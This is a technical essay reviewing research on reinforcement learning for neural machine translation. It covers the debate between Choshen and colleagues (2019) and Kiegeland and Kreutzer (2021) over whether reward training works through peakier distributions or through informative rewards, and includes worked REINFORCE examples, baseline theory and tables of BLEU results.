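Jindřich Libovický reviewed the paper in January 2020 on his blog, Machine Translation Weekly, in a post titled *Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for NMT*. He thought the enthusiasm of 2016 for this kind of training had mostly died out by then. He accepted that the improvements were small and might have a different cause from the one originally given. He thought a more peaked model becomes surer of decisions that were already good, which "presumably helps in beam search". He doesn't mention the constant-reward run, but he was struck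 by the evidence that training almost never led the model to choose a correct word that the pretrained model had ranked very low.

Libovický had thought the gains were small because the quality of a single sentence is hard to judge and the better metrics were too slow to run on millions of training sentences. If Choshen and colleagues were right, he wrote, even a good and fast metric would probably not help much. He wondered whether the problem was the pretrained model, whose most probable sentences are often not its best translations, and whether reinforcement learning might become more useful once someone had fixed that.

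Kiegeland and Kreutzer were more worried about what the result would mean for human feedback. Researchers had hoped to adapt translation models to users by rewarding the outputs people preferred. If rewards had no real influence on the outcome, a model would remain limited to what it had learned in pretraining, however much feedback it received.

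## Why rewarding every output equally still changes the model

If every output earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 whatever the model does, so the gradient of the expected reward is zero. REINFORCE estimates that gradient without bias, so its updates average out to zero. Yet training on a constant reward raised BLEU in Choshen and colleagues' translation experiment, and in their simulations it made the distributions more peaked. Updates that average out to zero can still make a distribution more peaked, as a small example shows. It is harder to explain why a more peaked distribution should produce better translations.

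### One update to three tokens

Suppose that in some context the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Treat the three scores as the only parameters, and use a step size of 1. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE samples a token $y$ and changes the scores by

$$\Delta z = e_y - p$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the sampled token and a 0 for the others. Each token comes up with its own probability, so the average change is

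$$\sum_y p_y\,(e_y - p) = p - p = 0$$

For instance, the first token's score rises by 0.4 in six draws out of ten and falls by 0.6 in the other four. The table shows how each draw changes the distribution.

| Sampled token | Chance of this draw | Change in scores | New probabilities | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.741, 0.184, 0.075 | 0.728 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 | 0.322, 0.590, 0.088 | 0.891 |
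| Third | 0.1 | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 | 0.413, 0.279, 0.308 | 1.084 |
| Average | | 0, 0, 0 | 0.582, 0.315, 0.102 | 0.812 |

The entropy was 0.898 before the update, so on average it falls by about a tenth. The probability of whichever token is most likely after the update averages 0.663, up from 0.6. But the probability of the first token, which was originally the most likely, averages only 0.582, because it drops sharply whenever another token is sampled. So a constant reward raises the probability of whichever token the model samples, but on average it doesn't raise that of the token that was originally most likely.

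Entropy can fall even when the scores don't change on average, because entropy is not proportional to the scores. When two tokens are equally likely, entropy is at its maximum, so shifting the scores toward either token lowers it. These shifts cancel on average, but entropy still falls. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, nine draws in ten sharpen the distribution a little, the tenth flattens it a lot, and the average entropy stays at about 0.33. Most of the sharpening therefore comes from contexts in which the model was unsure.

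A reward of −1 reverses every change in the scores, yet the average entropy still falls, to 0.841. The drop in a single step therefore comes from the randomness of the updates, not from the reward being positive. The sign changes how often a draw sharpens the distribution. Nine draws in ten lower the entropy with a reward of 1, compared with only four in ten with −1, though those that do lower it by more.

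### From one update to many

The reward's sign matters more over successive updates, because each update changes what the model samples next. With a positive reward, if the first token comes up three times in a row, its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.74, then 0.81, then 0.85, and each rise makes another draw of the same token more likely. With a reward of −1, a token becomes less likely each time it comes up, which tends to end such runs.

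Choshen and colleagues tested a single REINFORCE step on realistic distributions. They sampled 10,000 of the token distributions that a pretrained Transformer produced while translating a standard development set, and applied one step with a reward of 1 to each. The average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The probability of the mode and the total probability of the top ten tokens both rose on average and in the great majority of cases. They ran only one step because they expected further steps to accentuate its effects. That expectation is reasonable for contexts with a lot of entropy left, but less so for very peaked ones like the 0.9 and 0.1 case.

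In the three-token example, the average drop in entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the step size: 0.086 with a step of 1, 0.021 with a step of 0.5, and less than 0.001 with a step of 0.1. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its speed in real training.

A real translation model also rarely sees the same context more than a few times, so a token has few chances to be sampled and reinforced in the same context. Any self-reinforcement has to work through the parameters that contexts share. For example, raising the probability of "convene" in one sentence makes it a little more likely in similar ones. The updates to shared parameters still average zero at any given moment, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the network computes its scores.

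The updates cancel on average only if they are applied unchanged. Some translation systems clip the gradient, shrinking any update longer than a set limit. In the three-token example, the update after a draw of the first token has a length of 0.51, and the updates after the second and third have lengths of 0.93 and 1.12. Clipping them all to 0.5 hardly changes the common update but roughly halves the rare ones. They no longer cancel, and the favourite's score rises by 0.11 on average. The model therefore drifts towards the mode without any information about quality. The clipping in newer algorithms for language models works differently, but it could also cause such a drift. Choshen and colleagues advised against gradient clipping, arguing that it breaks REINFORCE's assumptions, and didn't use it in their reinforcement learning runs. They did use Adam, an optimizer that divides each update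 by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A large gradient also raises the average that divides it, so Adam may have a similar but weaker effect.

### What a baseline removes

The update uses the reward minus the baseline, so in the three-token example a baseline of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the step. A baseline of 1 makes every update zero, and the model doesn't change. If the baseline is a running average of past rewards, it soon gets close to 1 and training on a constant reward stops.

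A BLEU reward seldom equals the baseline exactly, but subtracting the baseline should still remove most of the movement unrelated to quality. Suppose the rewards average 0.3 and typically lie within 0.1 of that. The mean of the squared reward is then about 0.10 without a baseline and 0.01 with one, so the random part of the sharpening would shrink to about a tenth of its size. This fits the 2019 run with centred rewards, in which the model stopped learning.

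This explanation fits Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results less well. When they trained on familiar text with a BLEU reward, the total probability of the top ten tokens rose by 11.5% without a baseline and by 12.5% with an average-reward baseline. If positive rewards had been the main cause of the peakiness, the baseline should have reduced it. Peakiness probably rose even with the baseline because a model that learns which tokens earn high rewards also gives those tokens more probability. Peakiness can therefore rise whether or not the reward works.

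Most researchers had valued baselines for making updates less noisy. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated that benefit from the baseline's effect on how quickly the policy commits to an action. The variance of the updates is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the value that minimizes it give the same variance. They compared two such baselines on a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the worst action about 88% of the time and the best less than 1% of the time. With the low baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action. With the high baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action, though possibly more slowly.

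When the baseline is low, nearly every reward lies above it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal. When the baseline is high, most rewards lie below it, and the policy moves away from its recent choices. A constant positive reward without a baseline is the extreme committal case, because it reinforces every choice equally.

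They found the same tendency in a task with many steps, a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms with goals of different value. With lower baselines, the policy's entropy fell faster, and with the lowest baseline, the policy got stuck and never reached any goal. This task is somewhat closer to translation, where a model also makes a long series of choices, although a translation model has far more options at each step.

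### Whether the model can get stuck

These experiments mostly used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update. With a softmax policy, the sampled action's score changes by

$$\alpha\,\frac{r-b}{p}$$

where $p$ is the action's probability. In plain REINFORCE the change is $\alpha\,(r-b)(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as the action becomes certain. The natural version keeps pushing at full strength. In a choice between two actions worth 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1, it locked onto the worthless one in 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs, depending on the step size.

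In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) defined a measure of this difference, the committal rate. It describes how fast the total probability of all other actions shrinks if the policy samples the same action $a$ at every update. The rate is the largest power $\kappa$ for which that probability shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^{\kappa}$ after $t$ updates (strictly, the supremum of such powers). They proved that a method is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

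The threshold comes from multiplying probabilities. If the chance of sampling anything else is $1/t$ at step $t$, the chance of never doing so between step 2 and step $T$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)=\frac{1}{T}$$

which goes to zero, so another action is bound to come up eventually. If the chance instead halves at every step, starting from one half, the product levels off at about 0.29. The policy then has a 29% chance of repeating itself forever.

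Mei and colleagues showed that plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 for any action with a positive reward, while the natural version has an infinite rate. A constant reward of 1 gives every token a positive reward, so plain REINFORCE would become very sure of some token but not stay stuck on it forever, because another token would eventually be sampled. That guarantee assumes an unlimited number of updates, and translation training lasts only a few dozen epochs. Chung and colleagues found that, in practice, plain policy gradient with a negative baseline could still stay close to an inferior policy.

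A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), studied the natural policy gradient method with a baseline equal to the policy's current expected reward. With suitable step sizes, this baseline guarantees that the policy reaches the best action, even though the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without it. The baseline works by keeping the updates from shrinking any action's probability too quickly. If every output received the same reward, the baseline would equal that reward, and training would stop.

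The theory supports the general mechanism behind Choshen and colleagues' explanation, that uncentred positive rewards make a policy concentrate probability on the actions it samples. But the proofs concern small problems in which each action has its own parameter, and they give no estimate of the effect in a translation model.

### The built-in baseline of minimum risk training

Minimum risk training compares several sampled translations with one another, which gives it a kind of baseline automatically. It draws a sample of $k$ translations, with probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_k$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and maximizes

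$$\tilde R = Q_1 r_1 + \dots + Q_k r_k, \qquad Q_i = \frac{P_i^{\alpha}}{P_1^{\alpha} + \dots + P_k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a smoothing setting, not the learning rate. Values near zero give all the samples almost equal weight. The gradient works out as

$$\nabla \tilde R = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} Q_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla \log P_i$$

where $\bar r$ is the weighted average reward within the sample. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also note the resemblance to a reward baseline. If all rewards are equal, every bracket is zero and the model stays as it is.

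The comparison also keeps the scores of unsampled tokens from falling. Suppose the sample consists of the first and second tokens from the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\alpha = 1$. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the average reward is 2/3. The first token's score rises by 2/9 of a step, the second's falls by 2/9, and the third's doesn't change. Under REINFORCE, the third token's score would have fallen as the rewarded token's rose. Choshen and colleagues simulated minimum risk training with samples of 20 and found only a small rise in peakiness, which they attributed to this contrast.

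The drawback is that the method no longer maximizes the expected reward. Choshen and colleagues proved this with a model that has three possible outputs and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is

$$R(\theta)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\theta-\theta^2$$

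and peaks at $\theta = 0.25$. Raising $\theta$ makes the best output more likely, but it also makes the worst one more likely, and at a growing rate. With samples of two and $\alpha = 1$, minimum risk training goes past the peak and settles near 0.295.

It overshoots because a sample of two can't contain all three outputs. When the sample contains a and c, the objective accounts for a being better than c, but not for the increase in b that a higher $\theta$ also produces. Pairs that contain b push $\theta$ in the opposite direction, but at 0.25 their effect is still too weak to balance that of the other pairs.

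In this example, the expected reward is 0.5625 at its peak and about 0.5605 where training settles, a loss of less than half a percent. Choshen and colleagues add that rewriting the parameter could put the two values of $\theta$ arbitrarily far apart, but this would not change the two distributions over outputs or their expected rewards. The example shows that minimum risk training can converge to a point that does not maximize expected reward. It gives little reason to expect large losses in translation, where, as Choshen and colleagues acknowledge, the method had produced strong results.

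### Whether a sharper model should translate better

Choshen and colleagues expected a more peaked model to score higher on BLEU because of Caccia and colleagues' work on generating text from scratch. On news text, Caccia and colleagues got a BLEU of 32, counting word sequences of up to five, from an ordinary language model at a temperature of 0.8. The best of five models trained against a discriminator scored 27, and real news articles scored 23. The language model's text therefore overlapped more with the reference collection than real articles did. It was also more repetitive, since its sentences overlapped with each other at 41 on the same scale, against 24 for the real articles.

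They warned against treating such scores as a measure of quality. When they set the temperature so that the model's BLEU matched that of real text, its sentences were sometimes grammatical but lacked coherence. To get good sentences consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU was twice that of real text. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) also found that lowering the temperature below 1 improved quality but reduced variety, although its adversarial model did slightly better than an ordinary one on a measure of global consistency.

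Caccia and colleagues also found that the entropy of their own adversarial model, which learned by REINFORCE, dropped drastically as soon as the adversarial phase began. They suggested that this drop made the model's samples look better, and so made the training look more successful than it was. They left open whether training had changed anything else. Choshen and colleagues thought their own analysis supplied the missing explanation of why the entropy falls.

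These results concern sampled text, which leaves a gap in the argument for translation. Uniform sharpening doesn't change greedy translations, but it can change what beam search finds. Suppose a translation can begin with A or B. A has two equally likely continuations, while B has one likely continuation and one unlikely one.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First token A | 0.60 | 0.69 |
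| First token B | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Best continuation after A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best continuation after B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best sequence through A | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Best sequence through B | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Beam search chooses B at a temperature of 1 and A at 0.5. The ranking changes because temperature acts on each token's distribution separately. Sharpening the probabilities of whole sentences would not change their order. Caccia and colleagues also make this distinction.

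In the example, sharpening makes beam search choose what greedy decoding would have chosen anyway. More generally, as the temperature approaches zero, the greedy sequence takes nearly all the probability, so beam search finds it too. This usually makes the translations worse. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's pretrained model for familiar text scored 33.49 BLEU with greedy decoding and 34.12 with a beam of five, so extreme uniform sharpening would have lowered its beam-search score by about 0.6. With a beam of 50 it scored 33.88, still above the greedy score.

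Mild sharpening could still help by correcting beam search's bias towards short translations. It raises the probability of the most likely tokens, so adding one lowers the translation's total probability less. In a choice between two tokens, halving the temperature raises a probability of 0.80 to 0.94, so adding that token reduces the total by 6% instead of 20%. Longer translations are then more likely to be chosen, which reduces the brevity penalty. Google's engineers found in 2016 that adjusting the beam search for length and coverage halved the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning, which is compatible with this explanation. But a length adjustment takes far less computation than a week of training, and a gain of this kind would disappear under greedy decoding.

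Training can improve greedy decoding only by changing which token is most probable in some cases, and a constant reward does not favor changes to the correct token. Suppose the three-token model is well calibrated, meaning that each token is the gold token exactly as often as its probability says. Greedy decoding is then right 60% of the time. After one update with a constant reward, the second token becomes the most probable in three cases out of ten, and in those cases greedy decoding is right only 30% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 51%. With smaller steps, the most probable token changes only when two tokens are nearly tied, so accuracy drops little, but it still does not improve on average.

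In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments on familiar text, policy gradient with a BLEU reward and no baseline added 0.35 BLEU under greedy decoding and 0.12 with a beam of five. Uniform sharpening can't explain any of the greedy gain, so the training must have changed some modes for the better, and the BLEU reward carried information that could guide that change. Peakiness fully explains the 2019 gain from a constant reward only if that gain came through beam search. Otherwise something else in that run, such as the choice of checkpoint, must have improved the modes.

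## The 2021 reply: rewards mattered when the domain changed

In 2021 Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward test and found that the constant reward gained almost nothing. On the kind of text the model already knew, it added 0.01 BLEU, compared with 0.12 for a BLEU reward. On an unfamiliar kind of text it added nothing, while the BLEU reward added about 1 to 7 points, depending on the method. In their NAACL conference paper, a direct reply to the 2019 experiment, they argued that Choshen and colleagues had neglected two standard tools of reinforcement learning: a running-average reward baseline and control over how widely the model samples.

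### Two pretrained models and one set of talks

All the reinforcement learning used the same data, about 159,000 German–English sentence pairs from the TED talks in IWSLT14, another shared data set. Only the model's earlier training differed. In the in-domain setting it had trained on these same talks, and in the cross-domain setting on 3.9 million sentence pairs from WMT15, the collection behind the 2019 experiment. After reinforcement learning, both models were tested on 6,750 sentences from talks that neither had trained on.

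Kiegeland and Kreutzer built their Transformers in Joey NMT, a small open-source toolkit that Kreutzer had helped write. For each German sentence, the model sampled one translation, and the training program used that translation's sentence-level BLEU score as the reward. The program computed the score from a reference translation, but the model received only the score. This imitates a translation service that learns from users' ratings without access to correct translations. Real ratings would be noisier than BLEU, so the experiment tests whether a reward can guide the model at all under fairly easy conditions.

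They compared plain policy gradient, which is REINFORCE without a baseline, with several variants:

- **Scaled rewards** stretch the rewards in each batch to run from −0.5 to 0.5, by the formula $r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} - \frac12$.
- **An average baseline** subtracts the running average of past rewards.
- **Temperature** makes sampling during training more varied (1.2) or less varied (0.8).
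- **Minimum risk training** compares five sampled translations of each sentence, without adding the reference to the sample.

The experiment also included three comparisons. The first gave every output a reward of 1. The second, self-training, trained the model on its own translations of the talks as if they were references. The third was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the real references, which shows roughly how much the model could learn from the talks. Each configuration was run three times from the same pretrained model. The table gives the average test scores with a beam of five.

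| Training | In-domain BLEU | Change | Cross-domain BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | +0.12 | 22.62 | +2.27 |
| Same, scaled rewards | 34.30 | +0.18 | 23.50 | +3.15 |
| Same, average baseline | 34.40 | +0.28 | 24.53 | +4.18 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | +0.56 | 27.08 | +6.73 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | +0.01 | 20.35 | 0.00 |
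| Self-training | – | – | 20.35 | 0.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 29.38 | +9.03 |

In the cross-domain setting, training directly on the reference translations improved the model by 9.03 points. Using only reward scores, minimum risk training achieved three quarters of that gain, policy gradient with the average baseline a little under half, and plain policy gradient a quarter. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.09 and 0.56, so chance can't explain gains this large.

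Uniform sharpening can explain very little of this, because it doesn't affect greedy decoding, where the gains were even larger. The greedy score rose by 2.60 points with plain policy gradient, 4.57 with the average baseline and 7.24 with minimum risk training. In many contexts, training must have made a better token the most probable one.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the contrast between the settings to how much the model still had to learn, since the in-domain model had already trained on the references used to compute the rewards. I find this convincing as the main explanation, but the cross-domain runs also used a learning rate ten times as high (0.0001 against 0.00001) and a model with layers half as wide. These differences don't affect comparisons between rewards within each setting.

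### Whether BLEU followed peakiness

Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that BLEU gains were not tied to how sharp the models' distributions were, as they should have been if sharpening had caused the gains. Their example is the run with scaled rewards, which beat plain policy gradient by almost one BLEU point in the cross-domain setting, although its distributions were no sharper.

That example is less representative than it sounds. The next table orders the cross-domain reinforcement learning runs by the average probability of the mode. The preprint gives each increase in this probability as both a percentage and an absolute amount, which together imply a value of about 0.45 for the pretrained model.

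| Training | Average probability of the mode | Change in the gold token's probability | BLEU, beam of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.45 | – | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | 0.81 | +0.082 | 21.58 |
| BLEU reward, scaled | 0.85 | +0.098 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward | 0.85 | +0.095 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 0.88 | +0.103 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | 0.88 | +0.102 | 23.82 |
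| Minimum risk training | 0.93 | +0.126 | 27.08 |
| Constant reward | 0.97 | −0.123 | 20.35 |

Among the six runs with a BLEU reward, the score has a correlation of about 0.97 with the mode's probability and 0.71 with the total probability of the top ten tokens. From these six runs alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that peakiness caused the gains.

The temperature runs also fail to separate the two, though they were meant to. Less varied sampling gave both sharper distributions and higher BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the benefit to reduced exploration, but they explain it differently in the two versions of the paper. In the proceedings, they write that the model has lower entropy on the new data, while in the preprint they write that it is less familiar with that data. The peakiness figures support the preprint's explanation. On the talks, the WMT15 model gave its first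 choice an average probability of 0.45, compared with about 0.66 for the model that had trained on talks. When the first choice has such a low probability, ordinary sampling picks many poor tokens, and a lower temperature filters some of them out.

The constant reward breaks the pattern because it produced the sharpest distributions but no gain. Self-training also nearly doubled the mode's probability, to about 0.90, with no gain. Supervised fine-tuning raised the mode's probability only to about 0.57, yet scored higher than every reinforcement learning run. (Pretraining used label smoothing, which would have kept the distributions flat if fine-tuning also used it.) So a larger increase in peakedness does not always come with a larger gain in translation quality.

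Changes in the gold token's probability may explain why peakiness and BLEU rose together in the other runs. Training with a BLEU reward moved probability towards the reference's tokens, and the six runs rank in the same order by this measure as by BLEU. Training with a constant reward also concentrated probability, but on the wrong tokens often enough that the gold token's probability fell by 0.12 on average. If so, much of the peakiness in the successful runs was a by-product of learning which tokens received higher rewards.

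Peakiness may still have had a small effect of its own through beam search. In the in-domain setting, the mode's probability rose by 17% at temperature 1.2 and by 30% at 0.8. Compared with the run at 1.2, the run at 0.8 scored 0.11 points higher with a beam of five and 0.08 lower with greedy decoding. These differences are close to the variation between runs. Sharpening could have added perhaps a tenth of a point, much less than the 0.41 that the constant reward added in 2019.

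Beam search also mattered less after training. In the cross-domain setting, a beam of five improved on greedy decoding by 0.61 points before minimum risk training and by only 0.10 after it. Widening the beam to 50 lowered the pretrained model's score by 0.25 points but did not lower the tuned model's. Kiegeland and Kreutzer read this as a sign that training the model on its own outputs had reduced exposure bias. Sharper distributions would have a similar effect, since they leave beam search with fewer close alternatives, so either could explain the result.

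### The constant-reward score that never moved

The cross-domain scores for the constant reward are oddly identical to the pretrained model's, to the second decimal. Three runs with different random seeds gave 19.74 with greedy decoding, 20.35 with a beam of five and 20.10 with a beam of 50, all with a standard deviation of zero. The development score, 18.86, was also identical. Yet by the peakiness figures the model had changed drastically, with an average mode probability of 0.97. Such a model could hardly produce translations with the same score as before at every beam size in all three runs. The self-training row also combines large changes in peakiness with no change in BLEU.

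The most likely explanation is that the BLEU and peakiness columns describe different models. If the development score fell from the start of training, the best checkpoint was the pretrained model, and the table reports its test score. The peakiness figures would then come from a model further along in training. This is an inference, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer don't describe how they chose the model in these rows. But the preprint says that the constant reward led to "deteriorating scores" with the usual settings. That fits a run that got worse, leaving the pretrained model as the best checkpoint, but not a trained model that stayed at exactly 20.35. The proceedings version says only that there was no improvement.

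Similarly, when Choshen and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold in the 2019 experiments, early stopping ended training "without any parameter updates", which presumably means no later checkpoint beat the pretrained model.

The toolkit's public code supports part of the explanation. According to Joey NMT's *Source code for joeynmt.training*, the program translates the development set at regular intervals, saves a new best checkpoint only if its score beats the previous best, and runs the final test on the best checkpoint. But the code doesn't automatically fall back on a pretrained model from an earlier run. Joey NMT's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests resetting the stored best score before adapting to a new domain if scores in that domain are lower. After a reset, the first checkpoint counts as the best, however bad it is. Without a reset, new checkpoints must still beat the old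 score, but the program looks for the old checkpoint in the new run's folder, where it normally wouldn't be. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used their own modified version of the toolkit, so they may have added an automatic fallback or gone back to the pretrained model by hand.

If the inference is right, the constant reward did even worse than the table shows. The sharpened model would have scored below 20.35, which would strengthen the case against peakiness as a cause of better translation. The row would also not be evidence that a sharpened model translated just as well as before.

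A second check used a tenth of the learning rate, in case the original rate didn't suit a constant reward. At the lower rate, the constant reward gained 0.09 BLEU on average and self-training gained 0.1. The preprint doesn't give a result for the BLEU reward at that rate, so the fairest comparison is between the constant reward at the better of its two rates, which gained 0.09 points, and the BLEU reward at its reported rate, which gained 2.27.

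The learning rate probably mattered because Kiegeland and Kreutzer also used Adam. Adam doesn't shrink updates just because they average out to zero, so the parameters keep drifting. At a high learning rate they drift far enough to damage the model, while at a low rate they stay close to their starting values.

Self-training is listed in its own row, but it adds less evidence than a fully independent control would. It was meant to test whether the model benefits merely from seeing new source sentences. However, a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 is already a supervised update with the model's own sample as the target. The two controls differ mainly in how and when the model produces the translations it learns from, so it isn't surprising that they failed in the same way.

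In the in-domain setting, the constant reward hardly changed the model. The mode's probability rose by less than 3%, compared with about 25% for the BLEU reward. Either the low learning rate kept the model near its starting point or the selected checkpoint came from early in the run. Either way, the run can't show how a strongly sharpened model would have scored on in-domain text, and the 2019 explanation depends on that case.

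### Rewards below zero

Plain policy gradient with a BLEU reward can only raise the probability of the translations it samples, while scaled rewards, the average baseline and minimum risk training can also lower it. For example, suppose three translations in a batch earn rewards of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, and the running average is 0.20. Subtracting that average gives -0.15, 0 and 0.15, so the update pushes the first translation's probability down and the third's up, and the second contributes nothing.

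| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Minus the average baseline | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Scaled within the batch | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In the cross-domain setting, all three methods improved on plain policy gradient: scaling by 0.88 points, the average baseline by 1.91 and minimum risk training by 4.46. The gain from scaling is the least certain because the plain runs varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.56). In the example, the scaled rewards are more than three times as large as the baselined ones, but Adam largely cancels an overall change in size, and the baseline produced the larger gain. The benefit therefore seems to come from the change in the rewards' sign.

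One way to see why is to split the BLEU reward into two parts:

$$r(y) = \bar r + \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

The first part is the average reward, which is the same for every output, so only the second part distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. Plain policy gradient trains on both. The constant-reward run trains on the first part alone, though the constant may differ in size from the average, and at the usual learning rate it damaged the model. The run with an average baseline trains on the second part alone, and it nearly doubled the gain. In this setting, then, the constant part of the reward was noise that made training worse.

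Minimum risk training also learns from five translations of each sentence instead of one, and it compares them with one another. A running average is the same for every sentence, so a poor translation of an easy sentence can score above it and a good translation of a hard sentence can score below it. Comparing translations of the same sentence removes this problem. According to the development curves, the extra samples also made training steadier, although both methods needed a similar number of steps to reach their best score. The paper doesn't separate the effect of more samples from that of the comparison. Kiegeland and Kreutzer consider the method less suitable for learning from people because users who rate one translation at a time couldn't supply the five scores it needs per sentence.

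Some ways of centring the reward didn't work. Scaling it by the highest and lowest rewards seen so far in training, instead of those in the current batch, made BLEU worse. A baseline that the model learned to predict brought no gain, as Wu and colleagues had also found in 2018.

Combining the average baseline with a slightly lower temperature, 0.95, gave the best cross-domain result for policy gradient. The preprint gives 24.86 for this run and the proceedings 25.02, so the largest gain is either 4.5 or 4.7 points. The two versions also differ slightly for the run at temperature 0.8 (23.82 and 23.71), but neither discrepancy affects any argument.

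### How the two experiments differ

Neither 2021 setting repeats the 2019 experiment. The in-domain runs are the closest, because the model had already trained on the text and references used for the rewards, but nearly every other choice differed.

| | 2019 | 2021, in-domain | 2021, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | WMT15 | IWSLT14 talks | WMT15 |
| Reinforcement learning data | WMT15 | IWSLT14 talks | IWSLT14 talks |
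| Test data | News, 2014 | IWSLT14 talks | IWSLT14 talks |
| BLEU reward | For each token, averaged over 20 sampled endings | One score per sentence | One score per sentence |
| Learning rate | 0.005, with warm-up and decay | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Embedding size | 512 | 256 | 128 |
| Spread over repeated runs | Not reported | Three runs | Three runs |

The learning rates appear to differ the most, with the 2019 rate 500 times that of the 2021 in-domain run. The actual difference may be smaller, because the 2019 rate started low, rose over 4,000 steps and then decayed. Still, much larger steps would make random updates sharpen the model faster, so the 2019 constant-reward run may have sharpened a model already familiar with the domain far more than the 2021 in-domain run did.

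The 2019 paper estimated the BLEU reward for each token by averaging over 20 endings, while the 2021 paper used a single score for the whole sentence. Averaging gives more information about each token, which should have favoured the BLEU reward in 2019. Yet that reward beat a constant one by only 0.01 points, while the cruder 2021 version beat a constant by 2.27 in the cross-domain setting. The quality of the reward estimate therefore can't explain why the two papers disagree.

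### What still conflicts

The difference in domain explains much of the apparent disagreement. Both groups found that reinforcement learning made distributions more peaked and produced gains of about half a point or less on familiar text. The 2019 experiment had no cross-domain condition, so its measurements are consistent with the large gains of 2021. However, those gains contradict the broader suspicion that reward training in translation works mainly through artefacts, because they came from the reward when the domain was unfamiliar and the reward was informative.

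Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that the small in-domain gains might explain the surprising success of the constant reward. This explains why the two 2019 runs ended up close together, but not why both ended up 0.4 points above the pretrained model. Having little to learn can't make a reward with no information produce a gain. On in-domain text in 2021, the constant reward added 0.01 points with a beam of five and 0.04 with greedy decoding. This conflicts with the 2019 result, unless the difference lies in the training set-up.

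The results for centred rewards conflict even more directly. Centring the reward had stopped Choshen and colleagues' model from learning, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer got higher scores in both settings when they subtracted a running average from the reward. In the in-domain setting, this raised the gain over the pretrained model from 0.12 to 0.28 points with a beam of five, and from 0.35 to 0.71 with greedy decoding. A difference in how much the models had left to learn can't explain the conflict, because subtracting the average helped on in-domain text too. The constant part of the reward, described above, seems to have produced the whole gain in 2019 but reduced the gain in 2021.

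The later paper has better evidence on both points. It reports the spread between runs and gives scores for its centred runs, whereas the 2019 paper has one sentence about its own. The 2019 centred run therefore more likely failed because of a particular setting, such as the learning rate or the stopping rule, than because centring prevents learning in general. The later evidence doesn't refute the 2019 gain from a constant reward. Finding the source of that gain would require rerunning the original configuration several times on WMT15, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer didn't do.

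The 2019 group doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. In the group's 2022 follow-up, Yehudai and colleagues don't cite the 2021 paper. They examine a different question, whether vocabulary size keeps reinforcement learning from correcting more of a model's mistakes.

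## Which translation errors reinforcement learning can correct

Choshen and colleagues also argued in 2019 that reinforcement learning can fix a translation model's error only when the model already ranks the right token near the top. Training may move that token from second place to first, but a right token far down the ranking will stay there. This argument doesn't depend on the constant-reward result.

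### The odds of sampling a rare token

REINFORCE learns about a token only by sampling it, and it samples from the model's own distribution. A token with probability $p$ comes up at least once in $n$ draws with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A token with probability 0.001 has a 1% chance of appearing at least once in ten draws and a 2% chance in twenty, the top of the usual range. A token with probability 0.3 has a 97% chance of appearing in ten draws. Thirty epochs on the same sentences, with twenty draws per sentence in each epoch, would raise the rare token's chance to 45% if its probability stayed the same. But the 2019 run drew only one translation each time it used a sentence, and its collection of sentences was so large that it probably repeated few of them, so the rare token's chance stayed close to 0.1%.

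When the rare token does come up, the update is too small to make up for the wait. The token's score rises by the learning rate times $r(1-p)$, which is nearly the same at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.01. Averaged over draws, the score of token $a$ changes by

$$\Delta z_a = \alpha\, p_a\,(r_a-\bar r)$$

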